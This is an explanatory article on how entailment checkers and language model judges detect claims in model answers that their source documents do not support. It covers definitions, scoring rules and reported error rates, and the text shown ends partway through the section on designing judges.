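# Measuring unsupported claims in model answers: entailment checks, language model judges and majority votes

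## What it means for evidence to support a claim

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Many products use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which gives the model documents along with the user's question and asks it to answer from them. The documents might be court decisions for a legal research tool or trial reports for a hospital's assistant. The answer may still contain statements that the documents do not support. People cannot read every answer, so developers leave most of the checking to other programs. An entailment check is a model trained to score whether a passage implies, contradicts or leaves open a statement. An LLM judge is a general large language model (LLM) instructed to decide whether a statement has support. Some developers ask several judges the same question and take the majority verdict. Measuring how often any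 of these methods errs first requires a definition of "support".

### Two senses of hallucination

Researchers use "hallucination", the usual word for a bad statement from a language model, in two senses. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements", so a statement is checked against the facts rather than a source document. Its example is a chatbot that was asked for the title of one researcher's doctoral dissertation and gave three different titles, all wrong.

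In its older sense, "hallucination" means text that its source does not support. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the input text. Researchers on summarisation then applied it to any part of a summary that the source document did not support, whether or not it was true. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez and colleagues, 2020) found such content in more than 70 percent of single-sentence summaries. When a summary added information that a reader could not infer from the document, that information was wrong more than 90 percent of the time.

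An answer can be correct about the world but unsupported by the document it is supposed to draw on. Suppose a document says the 2024 Olympics took place in Cape Town, and a user asks where the Games took place according to the document. A model that answers "Paris" is right about the world but has hallucinated with respect to the document. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), which gives this example, proposes reserving the word "factuality" for correctness about the world. This is partly because judging factuality requires an outside authority on what is true, and people may dispute that authority, whereas they can check the document directly.

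From here on, "hallucination" means a statement that the given source does not support. Under this definition, an answer that faithfully repeats an error in its source contains no hallucination, so even a perfect checker would pass it.

### Claims, evidence spans and three relations

One invented passage will serve as the source throughout:

> The trial enrolled 412 patients at six hospitals. Of these, 206 received the drug. Eleven in the drug group and 23 in the placebo group had a stroke.

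A claim is one statement, taken from a model's answer, that a reader can check separately. The sentence "The trial enrolled 412 patients at six hospitals and gave half of them the drug" contains three claims, and one could be wrong while the others are right. A claim also has to make sense alone. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) formally requires that a statement, read in its context, express a standalone proposition. A source supports the statement if an ordinary hearer would affirm "According to [the source], [the statement]". When Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) assembled test items from 14 existing collections for *Verifying the Verifiers*, they discarded about 42 percent because the statement, read alone, was ambiguous or impossible to verify. One of these was "This is not considered overpopulation", where a reader can't tell what "this" refers to.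 A claim must also keep any hedge in the original answer. Liu and colleagues insist that "X is likely true" must not be shortened to "X is true", and "the drug may prevent strokes" is similarly a different claim from "the drug prevents strokes".

An evidence span is the passage of a source document that a checker compares with a claim. The verdict can depend on where the span starts and ends. The first two sentences of the trial passage together show that half the patients received the drug, but the second sentence alone does not, because it doesn't give the total number of patients.

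In this literature, "span" can also mean the part of a model's answer that is wrong. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) studies span-level detection in this sense, with detectors that look for the word where a hallucination begins and the words over which it continues. An evidence span, by contrast, is always part of the source.

A claim is supported if a reader of the evidence would infer it, contradicted if a reader would infer that it is false, and not settled if the evidence permits neither inference. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) uses the same three categories, with the labels Supported, Refuted and Not Found, for 3,396 claims about decisions of New York's highest court. "Unsupported" covers both contradicted and not settled.

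Other authors classify claims differently. Seo and colleagues group contradicted claims with other unsupported claims in a single class, "not attributable". Liu and colleagues count only false claims as hallucinations and exclude those that the chosen reference can neither confirm nor refute. Researchers use the common terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" even less consistently. In many papers, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source and an extrinsic one adds something that the source cannot verify, but Bang and colleagues use "extrinsic" for a conflict with the model's training data.

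Contradicted and unsettled claims are worth separating even where both count as unsupported, because models mistake them for supported claims at different rates. Demir and Canbaz gave seven language models the full court decision and asked for one of the three labels. Overall, the models labelled as supported 4.3 percent of the contradicted claims and 15.4 percent of the unsettled claims, which the decision did not address. For one model, GLM-4.7, the rates were 1.2 and 9.6 percent. A checker can identify a contradiction by finding the conflicting text, but to establish that nothing in a long decision bears on a claim, it has to rule out all of the text. The same checker can therefore get very different scores on two test collections with different mixtures of the two kinds.

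### What a reader would infer

In logic, one sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is true. Few useful claims would meet that standard when checked against a news story or a trial report. Research on natural language inference, the task of labelling pairs of texts by whether one follows from the other, uses a looser standard. Poliak (2020) contrasts the two standards in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*.

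Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini set the looser standard for a research competition in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005). Under their definition, a text (t) entails a hypothesis (h) if people would ordinarily infer the meaning of h from the meaning of t. In claim checking, the evidence span is the text and the claim is the hypothesis. One of their examples pairs a text about a shootout in May 1993 "that killed" a Mexican cardinal with the hypothesis that the cardinal died in 1993. The cardinal could have survived into 1994, but hardly any reader would think so, and the organisers labelled the pair as entailment. In the guidelines for the next competition, which Poliak reprints, the test is whether "typically, a human reading t would infer that h is most likely true". The guidelines also let readers rely on common knowledge,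 such as that a company has a chief executive.

Korman, Mack and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Textual Entailment*, tested this wording against counterexamples. A reader who learns that John entered a raffle with a million tickets would infer that he most likely lost, but the text leaves open who won, so "most likely" is too weak. "Would infer" is too strong, because a text saying that Charles was enjoying a relaxing bath entails that he has no morbid fear of bathing, yet almost no reader would think of that. Korman and colleagues propose instead that a text entails a hypothesis if a typical reader would be justified in inferring the hypothesis from the text. Their definition is better for checking claims, since a checker already has the claim and doesn't need to think of it unprompted. But the annotators of the early PASCAL collections used the looser wording, so a claim that is only very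 probable can count as entailed there.

They also show that entailment depends on what the reader knows, and that adding text can remove support. "Phil Rudd is from Tauranga" supports "Phil Rudd is from New Zealand" only for readers who know where Tauranga is. A children's story that reads "And the tree was happy" supports the claim that the tree was happy, until the next sentence adds "But not really." A checker that sees only a short evidence span can therefore conclude that a claim is supported when the whole document does not support it.

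### The trial claims and their labels

Here are six claims that a model might make from the trial passage.

| Claim | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The trial enrolled 412 patients. | supported | The first sentence gives the number. |
| (b) Half of the patients received the drug. | supported | 206 is half of 412. |
| (c) Strokes were rarer on the drug. | supported | 11 strokes against 23, with a drug group at least as large. |
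| (d) The drug prevents strokes. | not settled; arguable | The passage reports one trial, and the claim is causal and general. |
| (e) The trial enrolled 421 patients. | contradicted | The first sentence gives 412. |
| (f) Strokes can cause paralysis. | not settled; arguable | True, but nothing in the passage bears on it. |

Claim (c) can be checked even though the passage doesn't give the size of the placebo group. That group had at most 206 patients, and 23 of them had a stroke, so its stroke rate was at least 11.2 percent, compared with 11 in 206, or 5.3 percent, on the drug. Claim (e) is a contradiction only because readers take "412" to mean exactly 412. Nobody is likely to dispute that label, although in strict logic a trial that enrolled 421 patients also enrolled 412.

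For claim (d), "not settled" is the best label, but a checker that returns another label has not necessarily misread the passage. The passage mentions a placebo, and a reader who knows how drug trials work may assume that the investigators assigned patients at random, which would make the difference some evidence of cause. Under the "most likely true" wording, that reader could label (d) as supported. That label is harder to defend under the "justified" wording, because the passage mentions neither random assignment nor a statistical test and describes no patients outside the trial. Another reader might take "prevents" to mean "prevents all" and call the claim contradicted, since eleven patients on the drug had strokes.

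The doubt about (f) concerns background knowledge. Most readers already believe that strokes can cause paralysis, and the passage gives them no new reason to. Under the guidelines, common knowledge can connect the evidence to the claim, as when a reader relies on knowing that Tauranga is in New Zealand, but it cannot replace the evidence. So (f) is not settled, though a lenient labeller might pass it as harmless.

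It is not always easy to tell whether a source supports a claim. Demir and Canbaz examined the 27 claims that at least six of their seven models got wrong, and found that models often accepted information that was legally accurate but missing from the decision. In one case the claim described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident", while the decision gave only the statute number. Demir and Canbaz label the claim Not Found and treat the verdict "supported" as a failure. A New York lawyer who knows the statute would arguably be justified in inferring the claim from the decision, so by the standard of Korman and colleagues the models' answer is right only for lawyers.

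Such cases are common enough to matter. Seo and colleagues set aside 159 of their 1,749 items as ambiguous, meaning that careful human labellers can disagree about them. In 38 percent of these the document was incomplete or indirect, in 30 percent the wording could be read in more than one way, in 20 percent the verdict depended on outside knowledge, and in 10 percent it depended on how exactly a number had to match.

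### Counting a checker's errors

A checker either passes a claim as supported or flags it as unsupported, so it can go wrong in two ways. The miss rate is the share of unsupported claims that it passes. The false alarm rate is the share of supported claims that it flags. Suppose that a checker examines 100 claims, of which 10 are unsupported:

| | Passed | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 72 | 18 | 90 |
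| Unsupported claims | 2 | 8 | 10 |

The checker's miss rate is 2 in 10 unsupported claims, or 20 percent, and its false alarm rate is 18 in 90 supported claims, also 20 percent. Its accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 72 plus 8 out of 100, or 80 percent. A checker that passes every claim would have an accuracy of 90 percent, even though it would catch no unsupported claims.

When errors are rare, a checker can score high accuracy without flagging any. In *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026), a test of language models as reviewers of written requirements, a model that never flagged a problem would have scored 74 percent. In one comparison in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, the words at which a hallucination begins made up 2.4 percent of the total, so a detector that marked none of them would be right 97.6 percent of the time. Accuracy can also rank checkers in the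 wrong order. Among the models that Demir and Canbaz tested, Kimi K2 Thinking had slightly higher accuracy than GLM-4.7 (95 against 94 percent) but also a higher miss rate (4.4 against 4.0 percent). Llama 3.3 70B reached 81 percent accuracy even though it passed 49 percent of the claims that the decision did not address.

Balanced accuracy removes the effect of the mixture. It is the average of two shares, the supported claims judged correctly and the unsupported claims judged correctly:

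balanced accuracy = 1 − (miss rate + false alarm rate) / 2

The checker in the table scores 80 percent, and the one that passes everything scores 50, the same as flipping a coin. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), which tests programs that look for errors in written reasoning, justifies this scoring on the grounds that a checker can get a perfect score on either share alone by flagging everything or nothing.

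Balanced accuracy also doesn't show which kind of error a checker makes. A checker that misses 40 percent of unsupported claims and raises no false alarms scores 80 percent, and so does one that catches every unsupported claim but flags 40 percent of the supported ones. The first lets errors reach the user, while the second wastes a reviewer's time. *Beyond Balanced Accuracy* (2026), a study of automatic power-line inspection, proves that different mixes of errors can give the same score, and adds that when a system may decline to answer, abstentions lower the score just as errors do. Balanced accuracy doesn't show how far to trust a flag either. In the table, only 8 of the 26 flagged claims are unsupported.

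Published error figures can't be compared directly, because papers differ on which class they call positive. Faujdar and Kadvani (2026), in *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, count a hallucinated answer as positive. Their entailment check had a recall, or true positive rate, of 62.5 percent on question answering, so it missed 37.5 percent of the hallucinated answers. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had LLM judges assess feedback on students' programs, and they count valid feedback as positive. Their judges' true positive rate was typically above 96 percent, which means a false alarm rate below 4 percent. The miss rate comes from the true negative rate, which was typically below 25 percent, so the judges typically passed more than three quarters of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5 percent of the feedback was invalid, so a judge with a true positive rate of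 96 percent and a true negative rate of 25 percent would still have an accuracy of about 91 percent. From here on, all error figures are miss rates and false alarm rates as defined in the table, whatever the original paper called them.

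## How an entailment check decides whether a span supports a claim

Entailment models learn from pairs of short texts. Answers and their sources are usually much longer, so developers split the answer into claims and the source into spans, have the model score claims against spans, and convert the scores into a verdict on each claim and then on the whole answer. How they do these steps can affect the verdicts as much as the choice of model.

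### Splitting the answer

Suppose a model gives this answer about the drug trial, with a wrong enrolment figure:

> The trial enrolled 421 patients at six hospitals and gave half of them the drug. Strokes were rarer in this group.

A program could treat each sentence as one claim. A finer splitter, usually a language model with instructions, would return four claims:

- (e) The trial enrolled 421 patients.
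- (g) The trial took place at six hospitals.
- (b) Half of the patients received the drug.
- (c) Strokes were rarer on the drug.

Claims (b), (c) and (e) come from the earlier table, and (g) is new. For (c), the splitter also had to replace "in this group" with "on the drug" so that the claim makes sense alone. Researchers call this rewriting decontextualisation. Some systems also discard greetings, headings and other text that contains no claims. Otherwise, the check would flag phrases like "I hope this helps!", which no source supports.

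### Scoring each claim against each span

Spans can be single sentences, overlapping groups of sentences, or chunks of a few hundred tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes). If the source is long, a retrieval step keeps only the spans most relevant to the claim. The entailment model then takes the claim with each remaining span and returns three probabilities, which add up to 1, that the span entails the claim, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). Some models instead return a single score for support. *MiniCheck* (2024), for instance, merges contradicted and neutral claims into one class.

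The table shows invented probabilities for the trial passage, in the order entailment / neutral / contradiction. The last column shows the probabilities when all three sentences are combined into one span.

| Claim | Sentence 1: 412 patients, six hospitals | Sentence 2: 206 received the drug | Sentence 3: 11 and 23 strokes | Whole passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (e) 421 patients | 0.03 / 0.05 / 0.92 | 0.02 / 0.93 / 0.05 | 0.01 / 0.97 / 0.02 | 0.04 / 0.05 / 0.91 |
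| (g) six hospitals | 0.97 / 0.02 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.98 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.98 / 0.01 | 0.96 / 0.03 / 0.01 |
| (b) half got the drug | 0.04 / 0.94 / 0.02 | 0.22 / 0.70 / 0.08 | 0.03 / 0.95 / 0.02 | 0.90 / 0.08 / 0.02 |
| (c) strokes rarer on drug | 0.01 / 0.98 / 0.01 | 0.02 / 0.96 / 0.02 | 0.38 / 0.55 / 0.07 | 0.86 / 0.11 / 0.03 |

The low score of sentence 3 for claim (c) is correct because the sentence gives the numbers of strokes but not the sizes of the groups. If 50 patients had received the drug and 362 the placebo, the same counts would mean that 22 percent of the drug group had a stroke, compared with 6 percent of the placebo group. Ruling this out requires all three sentences.

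### From span scores to a verdict on the claim

A common rule keeps only the best span. Write E(s, c) for the probability that span s entails claim c:

support(c) = the highest E(s, c) over all spans s

The claim passes if its support is above a threshold, often 0.5. With single sentences as spans, (g) passes at 0.97 and (e) fails at 0.03, both correctly. But (b) fails at 0.22 and (c) at 0.38, although the passage supports both. This happens because taking a maximum never combines evidence from different sentences. Treating the whole passage as one span corrects both verdicts. That works for three sentences, but a long source may not fit into the model, and some entailment models become less accurate as spans grow.

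Another rule gives priority to contradiction. Write C(s, c) for the probability that span s contradicts claim c. The claim is then

- contradicted, if C(s, c) is above a threshold for any span;
- otherwise supported, if E(s, c) is above a threshold for any span;
- otherwise not settled.

The two rules return different verdicts when spans disagree. Suppose the claim is (a), which correctly states that the trial enrolled 412 patients, and retrieval also fetches the sentence "The trial enrolled 90 patients". The check might assign a probability of 0.98 that sentence 1 entails the claim and 0.95 that the new sentence contradicts it. The best-span rule then passes the claim, and the contradiction rule flags it. The best-span rule is right if the new sentence comes from a report on a different trial, but the contradiction rule is right if it comes from a published correction to the same report.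 The probabilities are identical in both cases, so no rule that uses them alone can be right in both. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) describes a variant that multiplies each entailment probability by the relevance score from retrieval before taking the highest product. This helps only if retrieval distinguishes the two trials.

### From claims to a verdict on the answer

An answer with n claims needs one more rule. Two usual choices are the mean and the minimum:

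mean score = (support(c₁) + … + support(cₙ)) / n

lowest score = the smallest of support(c₁), …, support(cₙ)

The next table shows results for the answer above and for a corrected version that gives 412 patients, using a threshold of 0.5. The corrected claim has support of 0.98 from sentence 1 and 0.97 from the whole passage.

| Answer | Spans | Mean score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 421 patients (should fail) | sentences | 0.40, flagged | 0.03, flagged |
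| 421 patients (should fail) | whole passage | 0.69, passed | 0.04, flagged |
| 412 patients (should pass) | sentences | 0.64, passed | 0.22, flagged |
| 412 patients (should pass) | whole passage | 0.92, passed | 0.86, passed |

With single sentences as spans, the mean score flags the wrong answer only because (b) and (c) also score too low, even though the source supports them. Using the whole passage as the span corrects those two scores, which raises the mean to 0.69, so the answer passes despite its wrong enrolment figure. The lowest score flags the wrong answer with either kind of span, but with single sentences it also rejects the correct answer.

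Each rule's weakness gets worse as answers get longer. One false claim among twenty barely changes the mean score, and under the lowest-score rule, each additional supported claim adds another chance of a false alarm. *MiniCheck* cites model-written biographies of 110 to 150 words that contained 26 to 41 separate facts. If a check wrongly flags 5 percent of supported claims, independently for each claim, an answer with 26 supported claims has a 74 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁶) of failing under the lowest-score rule.

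*SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) tested such rules on six collections of summaries. Taking each summary sentence's highest score against any source sentence, then averaging these scores across the summary, gave a balanced accuracy of 72.1 percent. Using the lowest of these scores instead of the mean gave 68.8 percent. Averaging over the source sentences as well gave only 62.8 percent, since most sentences in an article have nothing to do with any one claim. The team chose a separate threshold for each collection, so the cutoff for the mean could be stricter than 0.5 where necessary.

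### How the method developed

Early attempts to check summaries with entailment models did poorly. Laban and colleagues report that one group used entailment scores to choose among summaries and ended up with more errors, while another measured an accuracy of 52 percent, barely better than guessing. They explain that the models had been trained on pairs of sentences but were comparing whole articles with whole summaries. In one of their examples, a model gave a 0.91 probability that an article entailed a three-sentence summary. When the summary was scored sentence by sentence, the highest scores for its three sentences were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, showing that the third was unsupported. For one widely used entailment model, switching from whole texts to sentences raised balanced accuracy from 56 to 70 percent. A model also trained on pairs from Wikipedia edits scored 72 percent either way, so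 the best span size depends on the training data.

*SummaC* also includes a version that replaces the maximum with a learned function that uses all the scores for a claim, because a single outlier can determine the maximum. If each of 50 irrelevant spans had an independent 1 percent chance of a high score, an unsupported claim would pass 39 percent of the time. The learned version reached 74.4 percent, compared with 69.4 percent for the best earlier method.

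*TRUE* (2022) compared 12 automatic measures on 11 collections of summaries, dialogue, fact-checking claims and paraphrases. Large entailment models were among the best, along with methods that generate questions and compare the answers found in the two texts. Combining the two worked even better, but every approach had trouble with long inputs.

Later work changed the training. *AlignScore* (Zha, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presented a model with 355 million parameters that matched or beat measures based on the much larger ChatGPT and GPT-4. The model learned from seven kinds of task, including question answering and paraphrase, according to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024). To score an answer, the model compares each sentence with source chunks of about 350 tokens, keeps the highest score for each sentence and averages the results.

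*MiniCheck* used synthetic training data that require a model to combine sentences. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support the fact only when read together, then a document containing both. Leaving out one of the two sentences produced a nearly identical document that no longer supports the claim. A model with 770 million parameters, trained on about 14,000 such examples and 21,000 from an existing entailment collection, reached 74.7 percent balanced accuracy on ten collections, close to GPT-4. Without the synthetic examples, it reached only 59.9 percent. The synthetic examples helped even though about a fifth of the labels were wrong in a sample of 80 that three researchers checked.

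### Three current designs

*Grounded in Context* (Gerner, Madvil and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker from the company Deepchecks, where they work. Its entailment model is an encoder, which outputs scores rather than text, and it can process only 512 tokens at a time. The system splits the answer into claims of at most 60 tokens, and a small classifier removes those that state no facts. For each claim, the system retrieves the most relevant chunks of the source, as many as fit into the 512 tokens alongside the claim. The entailment model scores the claim against each chunk. The final step combines the scores and gives low ones extra weight, as a compromise between taking the mean and taking the minimum.

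They tested it on RAGTruth, a public collection of model answers in which people marked the hallucinated words. The version built from public components had an F1 score of 0.72. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall (the share of hallucinated answers that a checker flags) and precision (the share of flagged answers that contain a hallucination). The company's own version, which uses an unpublished entailment model, reached 0.83. It missed 13 percent of the hallucinated answers and had a precision of 79 percent. It did worst on texts that a model had written from structured data, with an F1 of 0.72 against 0.90 on question answering. Gerner and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of chunking formatted data and a shortage of such data in training. All ten other methods in their comparison did better on structured data than on question answering, so this result needs an independent check.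 Gerner and colleagues also acknowledge that the small window limits how many chunks the system can retrieve, which makes it more likely to miss the right one.

*RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks each claim twice to handle evidence that lies in several places. Its verifier is an LLM judge, because a general language model with instructions, GPT-4o mini, makes the comparisons, but the procedure is that of an entailment check. The first pass compares the claim with overlapping windows of 25 sentences and applies the contradiction rule. In the second pass, the model reads the full source and decides again, using the decisive window from the first pass, if there was one, as a hint about where to look. The method flags an answer if any of its claims fails.

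In their example, an answer about a software subscription says that verified new users can extend their free trial once by seven days. One source sentence limits the extension to the free-trial plan, another limits it to new users who have verified their identity, and a third, two sentences later, allows one extension of seven days. A two-sentence window can't contain all three, so the first pass returns "not in context". The second pass finds the sentences and correctly changes the verdict to "entailed".

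In this example the second pass prevents a false alarm, but in the experiments it mainly flagged more answers. On 408 RAGTruth answers with more complete labels, it reduced the miss rate from 34.5 to 28.2 percent and left precision almost unchanged, at about 85 percent. On a larger set of 2,675 answers, the miss rate fell from 11.9 to 8.0 percent, but precision also fell, from 81 to 78 percent, and F1 stayed at 0.845. Window size mattered more, with an F1 of 0.74 to 0.78 for windows of 15 sentences and 0.83 to 0.84 for windows of 25 or 35. The results on the larger set call for some caution, because Yu and colleagues revised its labels themselves, and only where a language model disagreed with the original ones.

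In *ContextCheck*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to check claims without rewriting them. The model reads the source, the sentence to check and all the sentences before it in the answer. In their example, an answer recommends one of two phones and then adds, "Its body is made of titanium." The specifications list a titanium body for one phone and an aluminium body for the other. Whether the sentence is true depends on which phone "its" refers to, which a checker cannot determine without the earlier sentences.

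How often such guesses go wrong depends on the test. In *MiniCheck*, GPT-4 rewrote claims from seven collections so that each stood alone. This changed between 11 and 57 percent of the claims, but the checkers' average accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly, probably because each source usually had only one plausible referent. Yin and colleagues instead built tests solely from sentences that depend on earlier ones. On sentences from summaries of city council meetings, their verifier had a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each class) of 92.2 percent, against 79.7 for the best comparable model. When they removed the preceding sentences from both training and testing, the score fell to 88.6, so context explains less than a third of the lead. Much of the rest probably comes from training on summaries the team produced and labelled in the same way as the test items. On 14 standard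 collections of single sentences, the verifier's average balanced accuracy was 76.2 percent, less than one point above the next best model of similar size.

### Where entailment checks go wrong

Splitting a sentence into separate claims can remove the part that most needs checking. Suppose an answer contains the sentence "Strokes were rarer on the drug because it thins the blood." A splitter may return "Strokes were rarer on the drug" and "The drug thins the blood". If the source contains both facts separately, both claims pass, but the check never tests whether strokes were rarer because the drug thins the blood.

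Checking a whole sentence without splitting it can let an error through because part of the sentence is right. *MiniCheck* gives the example of a summary sentence saying that some airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control, "but experts disagree". In the source interview, the expert disagrees only about labour and concedes the point about weather.

Experiments do not clearly favour either choice. In *MiniCheck*, splitting sentences into single facts changed the balanced accuracy of seven trained checkers by −3.3 to +1.2 points and required two to four times as many comparisons. Splitting is more clearly useful for locating errors. When Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini mark hallucinated passages directly, without splitting or windows, its F1 fell from 0.78 to 0.73 for whole answers and from 0.40 to 0.08 for the marked text.

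Inference across several passages remains hard even when the model is given all of them. Yin and colleagues tested seven trained checkers on HoVer, a collection of claims that require facts from several documents. All seven had a balanced accuracy between 50 and 56 percent, where 50 is chance. GPT-4.1 scored 52, so the test items may be partly responsible for the low scores. *MiniCheck* acknowledges that its ten collections don't require evidence from widely separated passages, so good scores on them are little evidence that a checker can handle claims like HoVer's.

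Arithmetic errors are easy to overlook when the numbers in an answer also appear in the source. Yu and colleagues found a source that reported 100 people ill on a ship, 95 passengers and 5 crew, and an answer that gave 100 passengers and 5 crew. The original human annotators had missed the error. A model that outputs only a verdict cannot write out a calculation. Yin and colleagues trained a second version of their verifier to write out its reasoning first. This raised balanced accuracy from 66 to 71 percent on CoverBench, a collection with many calculations from tables, but the average over all 14 collections rose by only 0.2 points.

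Two texts can share nearly all their words and still contradict each other. *TRUE* includes a source sentence saying that Tommy Lee produced some tracks and Michael Beinhorn played drums on them, and a paraphrase that swaps the two names. A model that relies on shared words will score the paraphrase as entailed. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for such accidental matches. The test changes punctuation, capitals and spacing, or removes the best piece of evidence, and treats a match as less reliable if its score then drops. These changes would not expose the swapped names, because both sentences keep the same words. Removing the best evidence also penalises a true claim that only one passage supports, such as the enrolment figure, which only sentence 1 supports.

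A threshold that works on one collection may fail on another. *MiniCheck* tested checkers both with a threshold tuned for each collection and with one fixed at the midpoint, usually 0.5. With the fixed threshold, balanced accuracy fell from 71.3 to 62.1 percent for the learned version of *SummaC* and from 72.2 to 70.4 percent for *AlignScore*. *MiniCheck*'s own best model lost only 0.4 points, so training can reduce the problem. Developers without labelled answers of their own can't tune a threshold, so the fixed-threshold figures are the relevant ones for them.

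Sometimes no threshold would help, because the scores rank answers in the wrong order. In *HalluScan*, Cherif measured how often an entailment check gave a hallucinated answer a worse score than a correct one. On the same science questions, the figure was 77 percent for one small language model's answers and 33 percent for another's. Random scores would give 50 percent. But each figure is based on only 50 answers, and about 93 percent of the science answers were hallucinated, which left only three or four correct answers per model for comparison.

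### Repeatability, traceability and cost

An entailment model with fixed weights computes the same probabilities for the same pair every time, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines. If the hallucination rate changes after a developer updates a product, variation in the checker did not cause the change. Commercial language models do not guarantee identical results on repeated runs. Yu and colleagues ran their system three times with the randomness of GPT-4o mini set to zero, and its F1 still had a standard deviation of 0.014.

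The best-span rule also identifies the span behind each verdict, so a reviewer can read one sentence instead of the whole source. The learned version of *SummaC* partly loses this advantage because it uses all the scores. If nothing in the source addresses a claim, the check has no span to show, and the reviewer has to search the source or trust the check.

A trained entailment model is cheap enough to run on every answer rather than a sample. In *MiniCheck*, checking about 13,000 claims cost 24 cents of computing time with the trained model and $107 with GPT-4 at 2024 prices. If a language model first splits the answer into claims, that step adds cost and can split the same answer differently on different runs. A system avoids both problems only if it checks whole sentences or splits them by fixed rules.

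## How a language model judges whether an answer is supported

An entailment model makes only the comparison it learned in training, while a general language model takes its task from a written prompt. A developer can therefore turn a general language model into a checker without training anything, and can change what counts as support by rewriting a sentence in the prompt. However, the checker's error rates depend on the prompt as well as the model. In tests for Google's FACTS Grounding leaderboard, a different prompt cut one judge's miss rate from 94 to 32 percent.

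### What a judge receives and returns

A judge's prompt usually contains the source, the answer or a single claim from it, and instructions on what counts as support. Many prompts include the user's question, because a short answer such as "six" means nothing without it, and some include examples with the correct verdicts. The judge replies in text, and a program extracts the verdict. Developers often request JSON, a text format with named fields, to make the verdict easier to extract.

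Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, tested GPT-4o as a judge with a very short prompt at TREC, a yearly evaluation of search systems. GPT-4o received one sentence from an answer and one passage that the sentence cited. The prompt suggested checking whether the sentence would be true if it began with "according to the citation". GPT-4o had to reply with only full support, partial support or no support. Other prompts are more detailed, such as the one in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026), which instructs the hallucination judge to find every claim in the answer, check each against the source, look closely at dates and numbers, and ignore style and grammar.

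### Beyond comparing spans

Claim (b) of the trial example, that half of the patients received the drug, failed the best-span rule because the two numbers that support it are in different sentences. A judge that reads the whole passage can take 412 from the first sentence and 206 from the second, and write out the division before it gives a verdict. It can also work through claim (c), that strokes were rarer on the drug, which takes more steps. An entailment model must score both claims without writing out intermediate results.

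Judging claim (d), that the drug prevents strokes, requires a policy on causal claims rather than a calculation. A hospital could instruct the judge to pass a causal claim only if the source reports random assignment or states the causal conclusion. The judge should then return "not settled" for claim (d). A developer who prefers the looser "most likely true" standard can specify that instead. An entailment model's standard comes from the labels in its training data, so changing it usually takes new labelled examples. Instructions can also exempt greetings, opinions and disclaimers from the check, while an approach without instructions needs a separate filter to exclude them.

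A language model judge can do all this, but not reliably. On HoVer claims that have to be checked against several documents, GPT-4.1 performed as close to chance as the trained checkers did.

### Choices in designing a judge

A judge can assess the whole answer at once, list the claims and label each in a single reply, or receive one claim per call. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) tried several prompts on four collections of summaries in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. GPT-4o averaged 73.0 percent balanced accuracy with a prompt that presents a list of claims, and 76.6 and 77.4 percent with two prompts that present the whole summary. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did better with the list, averaging 67.8 percent, compared with 58.6 and 58.2 percent for the whole-summary prompts. The prompts also differ in other ways, and one of the whole-summary prompts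 comes from FACTS Grounding, where it still has the judge label every sentence.

Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared the two approaches with more closely matched prompts. When the wrong answers were common misconceptions that contradicted the reference text, judges that listed the claims were right 96 to 98 percent of the time, compared with 93 to 97 percent for judges that assessed the answer as a whole. The difference was statistically significant for two of the four judges. When the faulty answers were correct but incomplete, listing the claims lowered accuracy by 7 to 16 percentage points on one collection. The judges found support for each claim and passed the answer, but Zhang labeled omissions as errors. Those passes would be right under the definition of support used here, which covers only what an answer asserts. The comparison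 is also limited because the output format puts the verdict before the list of claims, so a judge that fills in the fields in order decides before listing any claims.

Two verdicts are enough to compute a miss rate. A third can separate contradicted claims from unsettled ones, but many prompts use it for another purpose, such as marking partial support. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) gives full support a weight of 1, partial support 0.5 and no support 0, and has no label for contradiction. *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025) has four labels. One of them, "ambiguous", covers partly supported claims, and the published faithfulness score counts those claims as supported. The judge in *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) gives a score from 1 to 5, so computing a miss rate requires a cutoff.

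Extra labels also create more room for disagreement. In Thakur and colleagues' study, GPT-4o and the human assessors chose the same one of three labels for 56 percent of 6,742 pairs of sentence and passage. The assessors were not necessarily right about the rest. Another person reassessed 537 pairs and agreed little with either, but more with GPT-4o. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 with GPT-4o and 0.07 with the original assessors. Tamber and colleagues tried a third label, "benign", for information that is true but missing from the article, like claim (f) about strokes and paralysis, but they went back to two labels. Of 84 summaries that people had labelled benign, the judge gave that label to 10 and called 51 fully consistent with the article.

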